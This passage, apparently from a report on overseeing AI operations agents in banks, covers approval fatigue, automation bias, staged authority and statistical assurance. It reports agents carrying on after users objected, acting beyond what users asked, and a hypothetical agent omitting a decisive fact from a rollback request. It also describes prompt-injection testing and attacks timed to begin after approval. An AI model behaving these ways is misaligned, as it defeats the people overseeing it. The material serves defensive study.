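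Requiring approval for the rules themselves can cause delays. Guda and colleagues say the lender's unnecessary identity checks happened because the agents kept applying an old policy while the new one awaited a reviewer's approval. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they describe the approval step as a remedy introduced after that failure. They suggest that while a newer version of a rule awaits approval, the system should refer the cases it affects to a person. In the payment incident, if engineers had submitted a new rollback rule because version 8.2 changed the storage format, the agent's request would have gone to an engineer while that rule awaited approval.

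## Does human approval catch an agent's mistakes?

Many of the limits on an agent pass difficult cases, such as a rollback that would interrupt thousands of payments, to a person. This protects customers only if the person notices when a request is wrong. Experiments and workplace data suggest that people often miss such mistakes, especially when they have a lot to check.

### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

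A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. Each form of oversight places different demands on the person.

| The person needs | Approval before each action | Power to interrupt | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The exact change, its likely effects and the evidence for it | A live view of what the agent is doing | A full record of what the agent read and changed |
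| Time | Enough to check the request before the delay does harm | Enough to react before the action takes effect | Hours or days, but less than the mistake takes to recur |
| Skill | Knowing the service well enough to question the diagnosis | Recognising trouble from partial evidence | Reconstructing what happened and why |
| Authority | To refuse, even while customers are waiting | To stop the agent without asking anyone | To reverse the change and reduce the agent's permissions |

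Naming a reviewer may achieve little if that person lacks any of these, as Steptoe also concludes from the OCC's framework.

Oversight can also begin before the agent starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers oversaw the agents partly by restricting them in advance and working out a plan with them. In the payment incident, before the investigation began, an engineer could forbid the agent to change the ledger.

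People may be unable to stop an agent that is making a mistake. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases in which people's work with agents went wrong. In 60 of them, people had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or take over and failed, and in 25 of those the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. These are counts of failures, so they can't show how often interruption works. But they suggest that an engineer needs a way to cut off the agent's access, because telling it to stop may not be enough.

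Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can't undo a payment or the leak of an account number, but it can reveal patterns that someone judging one request at a time would miss. For example, internal auditors traced the unnecessary identity checks described by Guda and colleagues to an outdated policy.

### Two hundred requests in a shift

The following figures are an illustration. An engineer who approves 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, without a break. If 2% of the requests are wrong, the shift contains four bad ones. If the engineer catches 70% of those, an average of 1.2 bad actions go through. In general, the number missed is

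$$M = nq(1-c)$$

where $n$ is the number of requests, $q$ is the share that are wrong, and $c$ is the share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches. With one such shift a day, about 440 bad actions go through in a year.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as the number of approval requests rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. By the 300th routine approval, the second reviewer is tired and likely to keep clicking "Approve", so the system that sends more requests may be less safe.

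A bank can't tell from approval rates alone whether reviewers are paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of its permission prompts, and describes how "approval fatigue" makes people stop paying close attention. But most requests may deserve approval. If 2% of requests are bad, a reviewer who catches 70% of them and refuses no good ones has an approval rate of 98.6%, compared with 100% for one who approves everything without reading it.

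Some approval prompts contain too little information for the reviewer to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. An engineer who sees only the name of a repair script also can't tell what it will do.

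### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

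If the engineer in the illustration caught only 45.5% of bad requests, 2.2 would go through per shift instead of 1.2. The comparison is rough because judging a rollback differs from reading a mammogram, and because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with 2% of the engineer's requests.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among pathology experts. They gave up a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. The experts had also formed their own estimates first, which may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice.

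*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people overseeing an agent on programming tasks, where the agent produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. They ran generic checks that didn't expose the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed likewise treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A payment release that credits the wrong accounts while reporting success could get past both generic checks and tests.

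Nearly all the evidence on human oversight in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) predates agents that work for long periods. These experiments therefore give a bank reason to measure how often its own reviewers catch an agent's mistakes, but it can't assume that their catch rate will match those in the experiments.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users switched to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

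Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic supplies the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The Decoder stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions. If that share holds for experienced users, they supplied such context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The data don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

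Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release, and that checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort. An operations agent falls between software and finance in this respect. Engineers can take their time testing a patch, but a change to the live payment service affects customers at once. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which would leave a supervisor little time to notice a bad rollback.

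### What happened when code output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main version. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

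| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The reviewers don't seem to have become lazier, since the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, although approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The shares and the growth in volume together suggest that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

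It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reviewers who approved without comment may also have read the changes carefully. The company was enthusiastic about AI and was not a bank, so a bank with stricter approval rules might instead see a growing queue of changes awaiting approval.

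*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects at 224 organisations. Among people running fleets of agents, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Across all contributors, AI-assisted changes received less review than others, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of the gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure.

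### An outage at three in the morning

Suppose the payment service starts failing at 3 a.m. By the time the engineer has logged in, the agent has diagnosed the problem and requested approval to return to version 8.1. It has attached graphs showing that memory use began to climb after the release of 8.2. All of this information is accurate, but the agent has left out that 8.1 can't read the payments 8.2 has stored. The engineer could confirm all the evidence and still approve a rollback that makes every payment fail.

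Checking further prolongs the outage. If it affects 2,400 more customers each minute, as in the earlier example, it will affect another 24,000 during ten minutes spent reading the release notes. The colleague who changed the storage format would spot the danger immediately, but is probably asleep. The agent's explanation may also sound more certain than it should. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), fluent language makes a model's advice seem more credible.

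In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts give in to wrong advice more often, but their errors appeared to be larger when they did. The sample was too small for the planned statistical test, so this is only weak evidence of what might happen in an outage.

Engineers can also trust an agent too little. *Log-Insight* (2026), a paper on a system that diagnoses incidents from logs, reports that engineers at first hesitated to act on the system's summaries during outages. When the diagnosis is right, that hesitation prolongs the outage. Developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted help finding the cause of incidents but no changes to live systems without human oversight. One doubted that an agent would have enough historical context to decide correctly, though an engineer woken at 3 a.m. may lack that context too.

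### Fewer requests and better evidence

Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The document also cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down, which is another reason to send them few requests.

Suppose 20 of the 200 requests in the illustration are consequential and the engineer reviews only those. The engineer can then spend 24 minutes on each, which might raise the catch rate from 70% to 90%. Over 100 shifts, four consequential mistakes would get through instead of 12. But the other 180 requests in each shift would run without review, so 360 lesser mistakes would get through instead of 108. Ignoring the time saved, the change is worthwhile if a consequential mistake does more than about 32 times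 as much harm as a lesser one. Paying salaries twice easily does that much more harm than restarting an internal reporting tool unnecessarily. Automated runtime checks could also catch some of the lesser mistakes.

If only consequential actions need human approval, someone has to decide which actions are consequential. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, but an AI model classified them, and much of the sample was ordinary coding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes agents doing more than their users had asked while staying within their permissions, so a harmful action may never trigger a request for approval.

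For the requests that remain, the agent should have to show its source evidence. Log-Insight's reports list the exact figures behind each suspected cause, such as a server address that appeared in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the successful ones. Engineers can verify these figures in the original data in under 30 seconds. This makes the figures more useful than a longer explanation. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

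Evidence that an agent has diagnosed a fault correctly doesn't show that its proposed repair is safe. A request to roll back software should therefore also include a test result showing that the older version can read the newer version's data. If the request form has a field for this result, the approver can more easily notice when it is missing. Asking engineers to record their own view before they see the agent's also reduces over-reliance on the agent, though even a minute's delay matters during an outage.

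### Testing reviewers and keeping them in practice

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether people catch them. This would replace the assumed 70% with a rough measurement. If an engineer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the engineer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The deployment tooling would have to block planted requests even if the engineer approves them. The test would probably overstate how well people check at night, because planting errors during a real outage would be reckless.

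Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could also use to judge performance. They recommend responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

They also recommend rotating staff and having them regularly work without AI. This responds to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. To preserve its skills without prolonging a real outage, a payments team could diagnose old incidents on a test system without AI.

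The evidence that agents erode skills is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that an agent asks its user to authorise actions, not just evaluate results. That is a good reason to expect oversight to be harder, but it doesn't prove that engineers will forget how to diagnose a fault. Occasional practice takes so little effort that it is worthwhile anyway.

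### Who answers for a decision nobody had time to examine?

Suppose an engineer has 2.4 minutes to review a request and approves it, and it pays 20,000 salaries twice. Under Britain's senior managers regime, the executive responsible for payments technology may have to answer for the mistake despite never having seen the request. This may seem unfair, because people should answer only for what they could have known and prevented, and the executive could not have examined every request.

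But the executive could have known how many requests each engineer received, and could have hired more reviewers, reduced the agent's authority or measured the catch rate. If nobody had time to examine the request because of how the bank had organised the work, it is fair to hold the executive accountable. It would be much less fair if the bank had tested its reviewers and given them enough time, and a careful expert would also have missed the mistake.

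A bank is responsible for its agent's mistakes whether or not it finds someone to blame. In October 2026 Ramesh Lakshminarayanan, chief information officer of India's HDFC Bank, said that responsibility for an autonomous agent, "whatever it does, will finally come back to the bank" (Mathur, *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*). He was discussing agents that act for customers, and the argument is stronger for an agent that the bank itself chose and gave access to its systems. Rajesh Prasad, a director of Punjab National Bank, made a comparison with lending, where a bank remains responsible for a bad loan even if it took precautions. A bank can accept such a loss without blaming the loan officer, and it can compensate customers for an agent's mistake in the same way.

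When an agent's mistake gets through, the engineer who approved it is the easiest person to blame, because the approval carries their name. This gives a bank a reason to keep an approval step even if it catches few mistakes. If each approval record also showed what evidence the engineer saw, how much time they had and how many other requests were waiting, the bank would find it harder to blame them for mistakes caused by an impossible workload.

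## What evidence should a bank have before giving an agent more authority?

People who approve an agent's actions miss some of its mistakes, and an agent that acts within limits works without this check. A bank therefore needs evidence of how the agent behaves before letting it act either with approval or within limits. Banks have long tested statistical models before using them, but a single round of tests provides much less evidence about an agent than about a statistical model.

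### Why one validation is not enough

To validate a formula that predicts loan defaults, a bank can run it on past applications and compare its predictions with which borrowers defaulted. The same application always gets the same score, so the results remain valid until the formula or the borrowers change.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives four reasons why agents are different: an agent may take a different path each time, it chooses its own tools, it may depend on other agents, and it often runs on a model that an outside supplier can update without asking the bank. In the payment incident, one run might start with the change record and find the faulty release. Another might start with the fraud check, which produces the most alerts, and ask to restart it. A single test would show only one of these paths.

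*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether repeated runs reach the same result, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. The steps matter to a bank even when the result is always right, because an agent that takes different steps each time may read different customers' records.

An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and the documents it retrieves, as well as on its model. The agents that Guda and colleagues helped deploy demanded unnecessary identity checks because of an old policy document, and a test of the model alone would have missed that. A bank should record the version of every part, test the parts together, and repeat each test. Even then, every incident will involve logs and tickets that were not in the tests. The April 2026 US guidance on model risk does not cover agents, so American banks have to design their own tests.

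### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by the setting in which somebody tested the system.

| Grade | Setting | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | A design that nobody has tested | The design is feasible | Any claim about performance |
| E1, benchmark | Public or constructed data, including deliberately introduced faults | One agent is more accurate than another | How the agent copes with faults that arise naturally |
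| E2, production replay | Past incidents, analysed offline | Accuracy on realistic cases | Accuracy without hindsight |
| E3, deployment or user study | Staff use the system, or it runs in shadow mode | People use it in practice | Outages became shorter or less harmful |
| E4, controlled outcome | A live comparison that measures recovery and side effects | The system improved results | Results with more authority than it had in the comparison |

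A bank can use the scale to judge suppliers' claims. SRE-Marathon and SREGym are both E1, although their test systems were running live. Macquarie's 59 percent fall in critical incidents looks like E3 at most, because the bank changed its release process at the same time and reported no comparison group.

A grade applies only to the part of a system that was tested. If a supplier has run its log collector in live systems for a year but tested its diagnoses only on old incidents, the diagnoses are still at E2. Twelve of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited have some E3 evidence, but most of that evidence concerns advice or investigation.

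A bank needs to know the number of cases as well as the grade, because the grades don't measure the amount of evidence. A live comparison of ten rollbacks would count as E4, but it would reveal little about an accident that happens once in 1,000 rollbacks.

### A staged path for the payments agent

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the first action a bank hands over to an agent should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Rolling back the payment service is a poor first choice, because it is rarely needed and the bank can't undo the payments that went wrong in the meantime. A bank could start with an internal reporting tool and grant permission separately for each action on each service.

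| Stage | What the agent does | What the bank learns | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Diagnoses past incidents | Whether the agent finds known causes | What a different repair would have done |
| Shadow mode | Investigates live incidents while the bank records its proposals | Accuracy before anyone knows the cause | The effect of the proposed repairs |
| Investigation | Gives its findings to engineers | Whether engineers find causes sooner | How well the agent would act |
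| Action with approval | Runs a rollback once an engineer agrees | Whether the rollbacks work | What would happen without the engineer |
| Action within limits | Runs rollbacks from an approved list, on a few servers at first | Results without review | Accidents too rare to have happened yet |

In a replay, the bank has to withhold everything recorded after the alarm. Otherwise the agent might find the cause in the incident report that engineers wrote afterwards. In shadow mode, engineers should decide what to do before they see the agent's proposal, or their agreement with it will be weak evidence. The agent already reads live customer data in shadow mode and may send it to an outside model, so the bank has to decide what the agent can read before this stage begins.

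Success at one stage doesn't justify skipping the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that evidence of good analysis doesn't show that an agent can act alone. An agent may diagnose 95% of memory leaks correctly and still choose a software version that can't read the stored payments.

The bank should set measurable conditions in advance for increasing or reducing an agent's authority. For the reporting tool, it might let the agent act without approval after 300 rollback requests, covering at least 30 different faults, if independent reviewers judge none of the requests harmful. The reviewers would have to assess the requests that engineers refused as well as those they approved. A named manager would also have to approve the change in writing. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) similarly requires evidence and a recorded human authorisation,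 so an agent cannot increase its own authority.

The bank might require approval again after any harmful or out-of-scope action, or whenever engineers have to reverse at least three rollbacks in a block of 50. If engineers normally reverse 2% of rollbacks, about 8% of blocks would reach this threshold by chance. If the rate rose to 10%, 89% of blocks would reach it. Some delay from false alarms is reasonable if the rule catches a real decline quickly.

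Several proposals make promotion slow and demotion fast for this reason. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three, five and eight review cycles for successive promotions, but immediate demotion after one critical error. Counting actions seems safer than counting cycles, because a quiet cycle may contain very few actions. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, adds a fallback that returns the whole system to giving advice if failures rise across the system. A bank with 20 copies of one agent would need a similar fallback.

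### How many clean actions are enough?

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action with probability $p$ each time, independently of what happened before. The chance of $n$ actions without harm is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A bank can ask how high $p$ could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

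| Actions without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time at 500 actions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Less than a day |
| 59 | 5% | Under four days |
| 300 | 1% | 18 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Six months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Five years |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the same method to criticise the common rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. They work for a company that sells controls on agents, but the arithmetic is standard. After ten clean actions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's failure rate is still 25.9%, so the bank can't yet distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is an upper limit, not the chance that the next action will cause harm.

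Demonstrations are less informative than they look. An agent with a 90% success rate has only a 43% chance of eight successes in a row, since $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. If a bank relies on that agent for eight incidents in a weekend, there is a 57% chance that it will fail at least once. Eight successful repairs in a supplier's demonstration rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below about 69%.

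A single failure in testing sharply increases the number of trials needed to show that an agent's failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful actions, or about 4,740 with one. At 500 trials a month, 4,740 trials would take nine and a half months.

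The bank must also decide on its stopping rule before the trial starts. Suppose it plans for 3,000 actions, sees one failure, and then extends the trial to 4,740. An agent can now pass with no failures in 3,000 actions or with one in 4,740. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *READY or Not* (2026) avoids a related problem by choosing its pass marks on one set of cases, fixing them, and then testing on cases it has held back.

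Even a harmful-action rate below 1 in 1,000 may not be low enough. At 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes 500 actions a month has a 39% chance of at least one harmful action each month. The bank might accept that for a reporting tool but probably not for an agent that pays salaries.

A more basic obstacle for the payment service is that rollbacks are too rare. A bank that rolls the service back twice a month would need 125 years to collect 3,000 cases.

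### When the sums break down

Replaying old incidents many times looks like a way round that obstacle. But 3,000 runs made up of 30 incidents repeated 100 times each aren't 3,000 independent trials. A rough correction for repeated cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per incident and $\rho$ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 59, and the upper bound is 5% instead of 0.1%. Repetition shows how consistent the agent is on those 30 incidents but reveals little about a 31st.

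Approved actions are also a misleading sample of the agent's behavior. As Taneja and Weber note, if engineers reject the bad requests, the clean record partly reflects the engineers' judgment. Once the bank stops requiring their approval, the rate of harm could rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Counting harmful requests instead of harmful outcomes, as in the condition for the reporting tool, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because reviewers will miss some harmful requests.

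The figures also hold only if future conditions resemble the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves how much testers can conclude about a dangerous task with several steps when the agent has failed every test run. But the tests can't show whether its chance of success will be as low in live use. For the payments agent, 300 good rollbacks between versions with the same storage format don't show whether a rollback will work for the first version that changes the format. A supplier may also replace the model before a six-month trial ends.

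Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that how much assurance a clean test record gives depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose an agent would have to complete four steps to cause serious harm, such as finding a credential, reaching another system, gaining permission there and deleting data. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails every time. If each failure in live use sends the agent back to the beginning, these 40 results support a claim that, over 169 attempted steps, its chance of completing all four is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress, the results support that claim for only ten attempted steps. An agent that stores a credential in its notes between incidents is closer to keeping its progress than to starting over, so a bank has a reason to clear those notes.

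Deliberate attack breaks the sums completely. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who does nothing during testing and strikes once the bank has approved the agent. If the bank then stops checking, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least

$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma)$$

where $H$ is the number of actions after approval, $v$ is the rate of harm under attack, $p$ is the rate without an attack, and $1-\gamma$ is the smallest acceptable chance that a sound agent passes the test. With 500 actions, a 2% rate under attack, no harm otherwise and a 95% chance of passing, the result is 9.5 harmful events. The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer test doesn't lower this figure.

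Singh tested this in AgentDojo's simulated bank, using GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model. Attacks that began after approval caused an average of 1.98 additional security violations over the next four tasks. He assumes that the attacker can tell when approval happens, but an ordinary criminal would behave in much the same way without deliberately timing the attack, because there is no reason to send the agent a malicious ticket before it goes live.

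### Adversarial testing and independent validation

In adversarial testing, testers try to make the agent fail. For the payments agent, they might plant an instruction in a customer's ticket, leave an outdated repair procedure among its documents, give a test system almost the same name as the live one, or prepare an older version that can't read the newest payments. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and ordinary trials might have missed it. The share of attacks that succeed can't be used to estimate how often the agent will fail in normal use, because testers choose the hardest cases they can think of.

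Narayanan and Nagaraj would require prompt injection tests, tests at the limits of every tool setting, and at least 500 recorded runs before the riskiest agents go live. If an agent may change up to five servers, for example, testers should try five, six, none and a negative number. Even if all 500 runs were independent and harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harm would still be 0.6%.

Testers can also send forbidden requests directly to the deployment tooling, without using the agent. A program can send thousands of these requests in a day, so the bank can collect far more evidence about the limits the tooling enforces than about the agent's judgement. If the limit is five servers and the tooling refuses every request to change a sixth, that result still applies after the supplier changes the agent's model.

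Independent validators then test the agent and review the evidence. The older US guidance on model risk called this "effective challenge". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) explains that reviewers need the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to have them fixed. A validator who can't delay the launch lacks that influence. The agent's supplier has the competence but little incentive to report a failure.

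Before a bank raises an agent's authority, Zhao and colleagues would have reviewers establish six things:

- which records support each of the agent's claims;
- which tools it can call;
- which of those calls change anything;
- how it expresses uncertainty and declines to answer;
- what confirms recovery or triggers a rollback;
- which grade of evidence supports the authority requested.

The validators should also write some test incidents themselves and keep them from the developers. A second AI model can help mark the results, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent, so people should check a sample. The validators will still know little about the model itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from model developers' safety arguments, but that developers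 don't currently provide them in a form customers can build on.

### A short assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about robots, says the claim should specify the exact versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. The following example is invented.

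The claim is that for the next three months, the payments agent, as currently configured, may roll back the payment service on up to five of its 100 servers without an engineer's approval, and that a bad rollback will affect no more than 3,000 customers.

**Argument.** Five servers together handle 300 customers a minute, so a bad rollback affects at most 3,000 customers if an automatic check stops it within ten minutes. The claim therefore holds even if the agent's diagnosis is wrong.

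| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change a sixth server | The tooling refused all 5,000 forbidden requests that validators sent | The agent might find a route that avoids the tooling |
| The check stops a bad rollback within ten minutes | It did so in 40 drills with deliberately broken versions | Every broken version produced visible errors |
| Harm stays on the changed servers | Engineers reviewed how the servers share data | All the servers write to the same ledger |

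The second step is the weakest. It fails if the older version credits the wrong accounts but reports success. The check would detect no errors, and the fault might continue until customers complained. The 40 drills provide no evidence about this kind of failure, because none tested a silent fault.

The bank shouldn't grant the authority on this evidence. It could add a check that compares a sample of payments with customers' instructions, repeat the drills with silent faults, and review the case again. Meanwhile, an engineer would keep approving each rollback.

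The argument deliberately relies little on how often the agent is right. It relies instead on the limits the bank sets for the agent, because the bank can test those thousands of times but can't collect thousands of real payment rollbacks. The steps in the argument still need to be independent of each other, and *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) warns that varied evidence isn't necessarily independent. For example, if the automatic check and the validators' drills both use the same error counter, a fault in that counter could invalidate both.

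*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage, and that agents undermine all three assumptions. The expiry date in the claim partly addresses this. Barrett and colleagues add that AI can now write a coherent case that nobody at the firm understands. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it. For the payments agent, a manager might have to predict what happens if the next release changes the storage format. Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

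### Can a bank put a number on the risk?

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, adapt this formula to agents:

$$\text{expected harm} = \big[1-(1-h)^T\big]\cdot\big[s(1-\psi)\big]\cdot B$$

The first bracket is the chance of at least one harmful action in $T$ actions, if each action has probability $h$ of being harmful. In the second, $s$ is the size of the harm and $\psi$ is the share that the bank detects and repairs. $B$ is the blast radius, the number of customers or systems the harm reaches.

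Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a month, and the probability $h$ that an action is harmful is 1 in 1,000. Each harmful action affects 3,000 customers and costs £20 per customer, and the bank repairs 72% of the harm. The expected remaining harm is then £8,400 a month.

The result is reliable only if the three factors are unrelated, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that they tend to rise together. Suppose that in nine months out of ten an agent has a 10% chance of causing harm, which would cost £1,000. In the tenth month several systems fail at once, the chance is 90%, and the harm would cost £50,000. The true average loss is £4,590 a month. Multiplying the average chance by the average cost gives only £1,062, less than a quarter of that.

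The formula also needs a value for $h$, which the bank can rarely measure for serious accidents and which an attacker can change. Not every kind of harm can be expressed in pounds, either. Nagaraj and Lee say that their figures are illustrative and that calibration is an unsolved problem. Their more useful result is a proof, within their model, that no amount of spending on detection and repair can bring irreversible harm, such as the leak of an account number, below a strict limit. Only preventing the action can do that.

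*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) measures an agent's risk by multiplying its uncertainty, a factor for how fast its beliefs are changing, and the size of the possible loss. If the agent is completely certain, its measured risk is zero however large the loss. In the payment incident, an agent that was wrongly certain about the fraud check would therefore look safe, although Dixon warns that confident agents can be dangerous. He tested the measure on the share prices of five companies and an index fund, not on IT operations.

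Dixon also estimates how well a control works by comparing incidents before and after its introduction. If unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20 after a bank introduces approval, the control's estimated effectiveness is 80%. But other changes made at the same time could explain the fall, as at Macquarie. The estimate is also unreliable when there are few incidents. A fall from five incidents to one also gives 80%, but even if the control did nothing, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 11% of the time.

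Other proposals are no closer to practical use. Narayanan and Nagaraj score agents on possible impact, autonomy and tools, but they tested the scheme in a simulation of 17 agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes an alarm for changes in an agent's decisions and demonstrates it on synthetic data. None of these proposals yet justifies letting an agent act alone, but a bank could reasonably use the scores to decide which agents to examine first, or to see whether limiting the harm an agent can cause would help more than speeding up repairs.

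### Does the evidence cost more than the agent saves?

For some agents, gathering the evidence would take more staff time than the extra authority would save. Suppose independent reviewers spend 20 minutes judging each of 3,000 requests. That is 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person. If engineers had been spending 2.4 minutes on each of 500 approvals a month, ending those approvals would save 20 hours a month. The bank would need more than four years to recover the reviewers' time, and it would probably have replaced the agent by then.

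The sensible response is to leave that agent at a lower authority level. Most of the measured gains come from investigation, and evidence for that is easier to gather because replays use incidents the bank already has. An engineer also still decides what to do about a wrong diagnosis. In many cases, the objection is therefore a reason to withhold unattended action rather than to allow it without evidence.

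Collecting the evidence also takes less work where actions are frequent and the possible harm is small. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would need 392 approvals on average to get 59 clean ones in a row. At 2.4 minutes each, that is about 16 hours of work, and an agent with a lower failure rate would need less. Banks with a growing backlog of patches for minor internal systems could collect this evidence within weeks, through approvals they have to do anyway. They could also use the same tests of their deployment tooling for every agent.

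Where an agent could cause a very large loss, a bank should weigh the cost of review against the loss it could prevent, rather than against staff time. If 1,000 hours of review cost $150,000 per deployment, the reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one loss the size of Knight Capital's in about 3,000 such deployments. A tested cap on the number of servers an agent may change might prevent the same loss for much less.

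## How is an agent supervised after launch, and what happens when it must be stopped?

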